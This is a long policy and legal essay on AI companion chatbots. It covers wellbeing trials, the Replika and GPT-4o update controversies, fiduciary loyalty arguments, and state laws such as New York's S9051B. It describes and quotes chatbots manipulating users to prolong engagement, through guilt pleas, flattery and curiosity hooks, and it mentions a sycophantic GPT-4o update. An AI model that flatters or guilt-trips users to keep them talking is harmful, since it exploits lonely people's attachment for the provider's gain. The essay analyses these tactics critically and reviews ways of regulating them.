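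People who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, socialized less, depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The regression coefficient on daily time was largest for emotional dependence (0.10), followed by socializing (−0.05), compulsive use (0.04) and loneliness (0.03).

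These figures don't prove that longer use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat. A bad month might lead someone to talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. The trial also had no group that stayed off chatbots, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the small overall falls in loneliness and socializing. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than a man who talks to his AI companion for four hours a night.

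The researchers did randomize the voice, and those results complicate the case against engaging design. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day and text users for 4.4, yet the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. Because the engaging voice increased usage, a comparison at equal time leaves out any effect of the extra minutes. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

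A larger British trial tested the warmth of the model directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of one of Meta's open models to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and talk about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

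At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and expressed more interest in having an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points.

The trial measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and found no detectable difference between people who used warm versions and those who used cold ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but that effect also faded. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

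Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a person can want something without liking it, as happens in some addictions. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern. Among people who also discuss emotional topics, the estimate is one more for every 11.

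The trial shows why the choice of legal standard matters. A provider that chose the warm model because it creates demand would have gained from a design that did its users no measurable good. Lange's account would cover this, but a statute that requires harm probably would not, because the warm model did no measurable harm either. The result also helps explain the April update, because companies usually train on people's first reactions, and people in the trial liked the warm model more at first than they did later.

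The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it does not show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Its participants came from the general public, and most had not sought out a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users spend less time with other people. But long-term users may already have been withdrawing from others.

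### Whether people return because it helps them

OpenAI's view that people come back to a product because it is useful has some support. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without it. The provider of that app would be right to treat return visits as a good sign.

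Time spent is also a poor measure of harm. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use. A loyalty rule that capped session lengths would therefore restrict many people whom the app wasn't hurting, such as Frank, the 78-year-old who talks to his companion every morning.

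But the relief from loneliness may be temporary, and its value depends on what the user would otherwise do. The same review describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, it suggests that a companion can help someone more than being alone would, but less than the human contact it might replace. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that heavy, dependent use can crowd out human contact, particularly for people who already have little support.

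The objection is right that a high return rate doesn't prove disloyalty, but it doesn't prove benefit either. Frank returns because his mornings are better with the companion, and Ruth may return because reply A has persuaded her that her friends aren't worth calling. A retention chart would count both as successes. Looking further ahead, as OpenAI promised to do, would catch flattery that people tire of but miss attachment that lasts without helping them.

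Providers could settle much of this themselves. They already assign users to different versions at random and count who comes back. Providers could also ask consenting users a month later how lonely they feel and how often they have seen friends, using the trials' questionnaires. If a version raised both retention and well-being, the provider could release it and keep the profit, even under Langbein's version of the trustee's duty. If it raised only retention, a provider that released it would have to explain why.

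## Changing or withdrawing a companion: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o

A provider can retrain a companion that it finds is bad for people, but some users may love the existing version. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model. Users reacted with so much grief and anger that both companies partly reversed the changes.

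### Replika's update of February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users in every country, so companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

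Luka gave users no warning. On February 12, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and kept the platform safe (quoted in giovanh's 2023 blog post *replika your money or your wife*). On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 go back to their old companions.

The change also affected people who had no interest in the erotic feature. The gaming site TheGamer describes a parent whose non-verbal autistic daughter noticed that her companion was behaving differently. The parent took the app away because the girl missed her friend too much. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide hotline numbers.

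*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% of all posts (4) to 0.65% (63). The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update that June. They also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 to losing it altogether.

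These are still forum posts, and a post containing "I want to die" does not establish a diagnosis. The researchers' two surveys have a similar weakness because they recruited participants from Replika's online communities. The 101 users in one survey felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but no closer to it than to a close relative. The 120 users in the other expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favorite car or brand, but less than losing a pet.

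Two experiments asked a wider group of companion users to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | Average mourning score |
|---|---|
| *First experiment (320 users)* | |
| Nothing changes | 8 |
| Nothing changes, and users may return to the old version | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, and users may return to the old version | 39 |
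| *Second experiment (302 users)* | |
| Nothing changes | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| The companion can talk to thousands more users and love hundreds of them | 40 |

Offering people a return to the earlier version of their companion made them less sad, but they were still much sadder than people whose companion had never changed. Making the offer when nothing had changed left people slightly sadder, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. The second experiment suggests that a provider can't assume users will welcome an improvement.

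### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. It presented the switch as technical progress. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, it gave users about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model for good on February 13.

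A researcher at Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 of the protest posts. About 27% showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, but the main cause of the protest was that OpenAI had forced the switch on users. The study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), quotes a user who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to "let us choose the earlier model again".

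De Freitas and his coauthors have since compared the two cases, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, which may have made the reaction milder. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and many people on its forum had no companion to lose, so the comparison can't show how much the advance publicity helped.

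### Lange on the power to revise a relationship

Lange thinks the problem starts before any update. His paper on companion relationships describes three things that people take for granted in a friendship: each friend's behavior comes from that friend, no outsider can rewrite that behavior, and no outsider can replace either friend while the friendship continues. Parents can tell a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire another nanny, whereas a companion's provider can change the companion's temperament.

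Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". The provider exercises it from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold the provider to account. If Ruth's companion turns cold, complaining to it is useless because the provider made the change. The companion may have promised to stay with her, but nothing in the conversation can ensure that it does. She has confided in it, and a company she never talks to controls what happens to those confidences. No one in the conversation can apologize, either. In Lange's view, even reversing an update is only another product decision and can't repair the relationship.

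He concludes that it is wrong for a provider to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, unless weightier reasons justify doing so. Novelists have the same power over their characters, but they don't draw each reader into a continuing two-way exchange. Knowing that a companion is software doesn't remove the expectations, because the provider designed it to produce them.

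Lange's argument is persuasive about promises but weaker about the provider's power to change a companion. A hosted companion that nobody could revise would keep every fault it had on the day Ruth met it. OpenAI used this power to remove, within days, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Lange accepts that external safeguards can only partly make up for the missing accountability, and that some of these products may be justified overall. His argument is most useful for working out when a provider may use the power.

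### What candor and good faith require

In his paper on fiduciary duties, Lange derives several of these conditions from candor. A companion should not say "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider is prepared to keep that promise. Before a material change, the provider should give users notice and reasons they can evaluate, followed by a reasonable transition period. Users should also keep their history and, where the provider's systems allow it, be able to take it elsewhere.

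Luka's update did not meet the notice requirement, because users learned of it from their companions' behavior. OpenAI publicized GPT-5 before its release, but users could not tell from this that they would lose GPT-4o. In 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, which was better but still short for ending a relationship that may have lasted more than a year.

How providers handle the transition does seem to matter. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) summarizes a study of 30 disruptions to companion services, in which poor support during the transition was associated with worse reactions. Yet *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of that paper, lists its recommendations, including a gradual "sunset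 mode", a deliberate farewell and chat exports that people can read.

An export has to contain more than a profile. As Ru points out, a system that compresses months of conversation into "the user likes to be comforted" loses the history behind that fact. Some GPT-4o users could reproduce their companion's memories and quirks on another company's model, but said the result did not compare to the original. A full export makes it easier for Ruth to leave a provider, though she may not be able to take the companion she knew.

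Good faith concerns the provider's grounds for making a change. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance, with its reasons. It is loyal and candid, but Lange says it still breaches good faith, because users never authorized it to reshape the assistant around its own idea of how they should live. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her.

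He makes an exception for changes that the law requires, that prevent abuse, or that protect minors and other people, as long as safety is the real reason. When a change rests mainly on the provider's view of what is good for the user, he would require a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets the user decide.

On this test, Luka had good reason to act quickly in Italy and to keep children away from sexual content. Removing the feature for adults in other countries needed a separate justification. Kuyda gave safety as the reason, but the company restored the feature for existing users in March, which suggests that it could have offered them a choice earlier, with stricter age checks.

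### The user's wishes and the user's welfare

Suppose the provider of Frank's companion replaces it with a less warm model that keeps mentioning the local lunch club. Frank is 78, and his conversations with the old version were the best part of his day. He grieves for a month. After that, he might go to the club and make two friends, or he might stay at home with nobody to talk to in the mornings. When the provider makes the change, it doesn't know which will happen.

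If loyalty means following Frank's wishes, the provider should leave his companion alone, but if it means promoting his welfare, the provider may change the companion when it has good evidence that he will be better off. The evidence so far would not settle the matter. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, spent more time socializing and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was small but remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

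However, 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity, and they knew that their fortnight's break would end. Frank would lose what he regards as a friend. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) is about people closer to his situation. Replika gave its users support, but using it coincided with more signs of distress. This is a reason for Frank's provider to check how he is doing, but it doesn't show that taking the companion away would help.

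The product may also have shaped users' wish to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its retirement. A provider that trained a companion on user approval can hardly treat the resulting approval as independent proof that users are well served. But most attachments grow out of the relationship itself, and a widow's wish to keep her dog doesn't count for less because the dog made her fond of it. The influence of training is a reason to examine the wish more closely, but a provider should also need evidence of harm before overriding it.

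Existing kinds of fiduciaries differ in how far they must follow the wishes of the people they serve. A trustee follows the terms of the trust, and may have to refuse a grandson who wants to spend the whole fund on a car because the grandmother who set up the trust limited what he could have. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer must generally follow the client's decisions about the aims of the case, but may advise against an unwise one. If a client's capacity to decide is diminished, the lawyer should still keep the relationship as normal as possible, and may take protective action only when the client is at risk of substantial harm and can't adequately protect himself.

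The lawyer is the better model for a companion used by an adult. No one else, such as a grandmother, has given the provider instructions about Frank, so only Frank can authorize it to act for him. The provider should tell him what it has noticed and suggest the lunch club. It should override his choice only in an emergency or when it has strong evidence that the companion is seriously harming him.

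### Paternalism toward adults

Not every change that makes a companion less affectionate is paternalistic, though critics could call any of them that. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. A company that declines to sell erotic role-play to new customers leaves them free to buy it elsewhere, and one that drops a feature because a regulator has threatened it with a fine isn't acting for its users' good.

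The charge is stronger when a provider changes a companion because it thinks an adult user has come to rely on the companion too much. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. A software company has no medical training, and it would go well beyond the evidence if it treated every attached adult as a patient.

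But leaving the old model in place can also do harm. A user might want to keep a companion because it agrees that his family is plotting against him. A provider that knew this and did nothing, out of respect for his autonomy, would be neglecting its duty of care. It would also be earning money from his subscription, which is a good reason to distrust its appeal to autonomy.

Providers could avoid some of these conflicts by asking users early what they want. When Frank signs up, or on an ordinary day a few weeks later, the provider could ask what he would like it to do if he started talking to the companion much more and seeing people less. He might want a reminder, a less affectionate setting or nothing. Following his answer would promote his welfare on terms he had authorized, which meets Lange's objection. This approach works only if the provider asks neutrally and lets him change his mind,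 and it would not help someone who was already in crisis when he signed up.

A provider could also correct an old model's most dangerous behavior and keep the model available only to existing users. OpenAI did a rough version of this when it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. This reduced the shock, but people had to pay to keep a companion they were afraid of losing. Attached users will tolerate a high price, so a loyal provider should charge no more than a reasonable fee for running the model.

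### Closing an unprofitable service

Even if a provider had to put its users' interests first, fiduciary law would not bar it from ever shutting down a companion that was losing money. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, a trustee can resign with a court's approval or by giving at least 30 days' notice to the main beneficiaries and certain others. A trustee who resigns and has no co-trustee must keep protecting the trust's property until a successor receives it.

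Lawyers may leave a client too. The Model Rules allow a lawyer to withdraw if this won't materially harm the client. Even if it will, she may withdraw for certain reasons, such as the case becoming an unreasonable financial burden. A court can still order her to stay. When she leaves, she must give reasonable notice, allow time to find another lawyer, hand over the client's papers and refund any fees she hasn't earned.

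These rules apply fairly well to AI companions. A provider could close an unprofitable companion if it gave notice, let users export their conversations, refunded the unused part of their subscriptions and kept their data safe until transferring or deleting it. The two weeks OpenAI allowed for GPT-4o would be too short by the trustee's standard, although OpenAI was withdrawing one model, not the whole service. Replika has sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99, and if it closed, it would have to decide how much of that money it had earned. A provider should also stop selling annual plans once it has decided to close.

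Finding a successor is harder. A new trustee can manage the same fund, and a new lawyer can read the file, but another company can't run the same companion without the model. The old provider could license the model or release it for users to run at home. If it were released, Lange would say that nobody outside the relationship could revise it. Nobody would monitor it for signs of crisis either, so release would be a poor choice for a companion with serious faults. If the provider does neither, it can offer only a farewell and some help finding company elsewhere.

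Character.AI had run out of money when it filed for Chapter 11 protection on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that on November 4 the court approved rules for selling its assets. Disney's $20 million offer covers only some of them, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, so the sale may not keep every character running.

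Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general have told the judge that Character.AI must address privacy and the protection of minors before it sells its data. A duty of confidentiality would support their position, because users confided in Character.AI, not in whoever buys its records. But a duty would not give a bankrupt provider the money to keep its servers running, so a legislature that wanted users to have a month's notice even in bankruptcy would have to make companies set that money aside while they still had it.

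## Companion chatbot laws that do without a duty of loyalty

The loyalty bills in North Carolina and Virginia have stalled, but by September 2026 twelve states had enacted other kinds of companion chatbot laws. Most of these laws require providers to give certain notices, prepare for users in crisis and keep some features away from children. New York has since gone furthest. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bans twelve kinds of chatbot behavior toward users under 18.

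### New York's twelve banned features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers far more than companion apps. It defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ChatGPT fits this definition as easily as Replika does. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, and chatbots that offer only customer service, research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements and can't discuss anything else.

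With a user under 18, a covered chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present anything as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions, except in direct response to a prompt
- use what the user said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
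- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- have any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage the user to keep secrets about the chatbot, withdraw from people or avoid getting help
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
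- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

Few people would defend a chatbot that does any of the last four things, but the first eight include much of what a companion app sells. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, has pointed out that New York's 2025 companion law treats unsolicited emotional questions as one of the traits that make a chatbot a companion (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The state now lists the same trait as unsafe for minors. North Carolina's bills would let a companion app stay on sale if it worked to prevent dependence, but a New York provider can hardly offer a minor a companion at all. Hochul seems to have wanted this, since she promised that minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (quoted in LaCasse, 2026, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot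 safety bill*).

The January version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would have banned flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final law allows the pronouns but bans flattery altogether, so a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her mediocre essay is brilliant breaks the law even if nobody is in danger.

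### Adults have to prove their age

A provider may offer the banned features only to users who are not known minors and whose age it has checked by an approved method. An adult who skips the check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child, so Frank, who is 78, would have to prove his age before his companion could say it had missed him.

Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, providers must check ages with a reasonable method that guards against evasion. They can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. They must delete the age data immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it.

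The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill contained two conflicting standards. The bill's definition of a covered minor required actual knowledge of the user's age, yet providers had to check every user's age. The final law keeps both provisions. They can work together, because the check determines who may use the restricted features, and the actual knowledge standard stops a provider from relying on a check it knows is wrong. But the Business Council is right that the law places a burden on every user, not only on children.

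The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. The attorney general enforces it, and a provider can't use its terms of service to avoid liability.

### What the other states require

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares the laws that states had passed by September. New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 and Hawaii's law were already in effect. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, will take effect in 2027.

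A companion chatbot law can require little of providers, as California's does. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The provider must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexual content. These rules would still allow a companion to beg a child to keep talking between reminders.

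An earlier draft would have prevented this. The version the California State Assembly was considering in July 2025 required reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. The draft referred to "a user", so it would have protected adults too. Neither rule is in the enacted law.

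Washington kept a limit on engagement, but only for minors. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a law firm's summary of the banned techniques, which include romantic role-play and asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The second example resembles the $70 offer Ruth received, but the ban would help her only if she were under 18. Adults in Washington get a notice at the start of a conversation and another every three hours, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

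| Law | Chatbots covered | Limits on engagement | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | None | Notice if the chatbot could pass for human; crisis protocol |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Reasonable measures against emotional manipulation of minors | Nothing beyond SB 243 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots, but not general virtual assistants | Reasonable measures against techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship | Repeated notices; no claims to be human; crisis protocol |
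| New York's 2025 law | Those that simulate a continuing human relationship | None | Notice; crisis protocol |
| New York S9051B | Almost any generative chatbot | Bans on specific features for minors | The same bans, until the user proves their age |

Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve states imposed extra duties toward minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and features that maximize engagement. California was among the ten, but its SB 243 doesn't restrict engagement techniques, so at most nine states did at that point. California and New York have since passed laws that do, bringing the total to as many as eleven, with Rhode Island the exception, though the rules vary and some may be weak. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) highlights prohibitions in both states' laws that SB 243 lacks.

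All twelve states give adults some protection by requiring providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. But Tobey and colleagues describe limits on engagement only among the duties toward minors, so none of these states' companion laws appears to prohibit a provider from manipulating an adult into a longer conversation.

### Foreseeable harm and the duty of care

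Instead of listing features, a legislature can also impose a duty of care, which makes providers responsible for foreseeable harm. Senator Blackburn's federal proposal would impose one on AI developers generally. California legislators have tried twice to do something similar for children.

California's 2025 bill AB 1064 would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but said he wanted a bill the next year that served children's best interests, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Connecticut enacted a similar test, which bars providers from offering minors a chatbot if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of specified harmful interactions. Connecticut's list of those interactions is longer than other states'. The test is hard to meet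 because a determined teenager can get most chatbots to say something they shouldn't.

California's second attempt became SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. A draft would have required providers to ensure that a companion did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The Legislature's digest of the final version omits that duty (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). From July 2027, a provider must instead assess and document the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, and submit to independent child safety audits. Brinsa adds that providers must take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviors. If a chatbot misbehaves once, a California company can therefore cite its procedures, whereas New York's law gives companies no comparable defense.

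One clear advantage of a duty of care over a duty of loyalty is that a provider can breach it through carelessness alone. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice, the provider may have gained nothing from it, so there may be no conflict of interest for a court to find.

Its weakness is that it depends on harm, so it would probably let a provider increase demand by choosing the warm chatbot from the British trial, which had no measurable effect on users' emotional health. The audits in SB 1119 could at least produce evidence about such designs, but they concern minors, and the attorney general must keep any audit report it obtains confidential.

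### A companion that is sad to see a user leave

Brinsa reports that the New York sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users set them aside, which makes the users feel guilty and keep talking.

Suppose Ruth is 16 and tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It replies with the guilt message from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This reply breaks at least three rules in S9051B, because it suggests that the chatbot has emotions, implies a personal relationship and makes an emotional appeal. The attorney general needs only the conversation and evidence that the provider knew Ruth's age or never checked it properly.

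Under a duty of loyalty, the provider could argue that the delay was trivial or unplanned. Neither argument would help it under New York's specific rule, which therefore works better than the general duty for this practice and this user.

Suppose the companion uses the curiosity hook that worked best in the experiment, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The message doesn't claim sadness or flatter the user. The attorney general could argue that wanting to say something implies an emotion, but that reading strains an ordinary phrase. The rule on engagement doesn't clearly apply either, because it covers only replies that override the chatbot's safety guardrails, and a provider may have no guardrail against keeping a teenager up late.

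The attorney general could try to ban the hook by regulation, but the power to add banned features covers only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The hook might count as deceptive if the companion has nothing worth saying, but deception is harder to show if it then tells her an interesting fact about owls. Washington's law has a similar gap because it covers prolonging an emotional relationship, which a reply that works through curiosity may not do. The discarded California draft would have covered the hook because it named engagement itself.

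A provider could also move its plea for users not to leave from the chat to a menu, like the one on Cute AI. S9051B mostly bans "outputs" that the chatbot generates, and a menu written by a designer may not be one. The attorney general could probably add such menus to the list, since they do simulate companionship, but until then a provider could argue that the ban doesn't cover them.

The largest gap appears if Ruth is 34. Once she has proved her age, S9051B no longer restricts what the companion may say to keep her from going to bed. She would have to rely on general consumer law, which has difficulty with emotional harm, or on a duty of loyalty if her state had one. The age check may even work against her, because the adults who most want a companion have the strongest reason to complete it and lose the protections. Adults who only want help with a spreadsheet may never complete it, so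 they would keep protections they don't need.

### When a fixed rule gets in the way

The same rules can stop a chatbot from doing what a loyal provider would want. In New York, a companion may still keep a suicidal 16-year-old talking while it directs him to help, but it may not say that it is worried about him or that it cares whether he stays. "Please stay while we find someone you can call" is probably safe, though a cautious company might wonder whether "please stay" is an emotional appeal.

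The memory rule creates a worse problem. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use what the child said to warn them. By the same reasoning, if a boy says on Monday that he has been hurting himself and returns on Wednesday to chat about football, the chatbot may not be allowed to use Monday's conversation. Oregon's law, by contrast, requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

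The law restricts the use of sensitive information about minors' health, although Hochul described the rule as a ban on keeping it. A provider could apparently store the boy's confession, even though its chatbot could not act on it to help him. Parents presumably want the provider to use the information only for the child's benefit, and a duty of confidentiality combined with a duty of loyalty would come closer to that.

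Critics had warned about such overreach. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that states were restricting companions before they understood the benefits as well as the harms. Its examples of benefits included teenagers trying out sides of their personality that they would hide in everyday life, and AI tutors that adapt to a student's pace. The Business Council added that students whose families can't afford private tutoring would lose most if companies withdrew such tools.

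These are good reasons to write narrower rules, but not to have no rules. New York could have banned pleas that follow a goodbye without banning encouragement, since a tutor doesn't need to express sadness when a student closes the app. It could also have exempted health and safety from the memory rule. ITIF's argument is weaker against outright bans on manipulation, because it is hard to see what a child gains from a companion making them feel guilty.

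### How fixed rules compare with a duty of loyalty

Providers usually prefer fixed rules because they can find out in advance what is legal. For example, a company can program a notice to appear every three hours and know that it has complied. New York's ban on flattery gives much less certainty because the law doesn't define the word. If a child admits to something difficult and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the Future of Privacy Forum isn't sure whether this is encouragement or illegal flattery.

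The forum's analyst Justine Gluck told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". While legislators were still considering the bill, Sepe (2026) called its definitions vague and subjective in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for the trade association CCIA. A vague ban is in some ways worse for a provider than a vague duty of loyalty, because under the duty the provider could defend a kind remark by showing that the remark served the child. S9051B applies if a banned feature appears "at any point" in an interaction, and the provider's good intentions are no defense.

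A court challenge may add to the uncertainty. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The bans on opinions and flattery are especially vulnerable to such a challenge because they directly restrict what the chatbot says. A duty of loyalty would do the same if a court used it to forbid particular replies.

A duty of loyalty deals better with new tactics, as the curiosity hook shows. A general duty would cover the hook, the begging menu and any tactic a provider finds in its next A/B test, provided someone could show that the design served the provider at the user's expense. New York's attorney general can add to the state's list, but only after noticing a tactic and writing a regulation. By then, a company that tests new versions every week may have moved on to another tactic.

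Adults have the most to gain from a general duty. Legislators are willing to ban simulated boyfriends for children, but many adults want one, and a ban would take them away from the adults they help as well as those they hurt. S9051B's list can't simply be extended to everyone for that reason. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider could offer Ruth a simulated boyfriend but could not make him cry when she tries to cancel her subscription, though a narrow rule could forbid that too.

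Providers can get around a list of banned tactics while obeying its wording, for example by replacing a sad companion with an intriguing one. They can weaken a duty of loyalty by arguing that a conflict wasn't significant or that the user agreed to it, and most of the evidence against them is inside the company. Washington's legislators partly combined the two approaches by defining manipulative engagement by its effect on the relationship and then giving examples. Richards and Hartzog's model statute goes further, combining a general ban on disloyal design with a set of specific duties. Under a law like that, a regulator could stop the guilt message with one conversation as evidence, and would need the company's internal records only for tactics that no rule had named.

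## How a duty of loyalty could be enforced

If Ruth's provider times its offers for when she is lonely, the evidence is in the company's files and her loss may be only $70. Whoever enforces the duty needs the power to obtain those files and a reason to pursue a case that is small for each user. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general already have some power to obtain them. Users have a reason to pursue a case but often can't get it heard in court. A licensing body could inspect a provider before anyone complained.

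### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they turn users' messages into replies, and how they develop and approve characters. A court hearing a loyalty case would ask much the same questions. But the commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and it was mainly interested in children. Such studies are also slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. It does not appear to have published any findings on chatbots yet.

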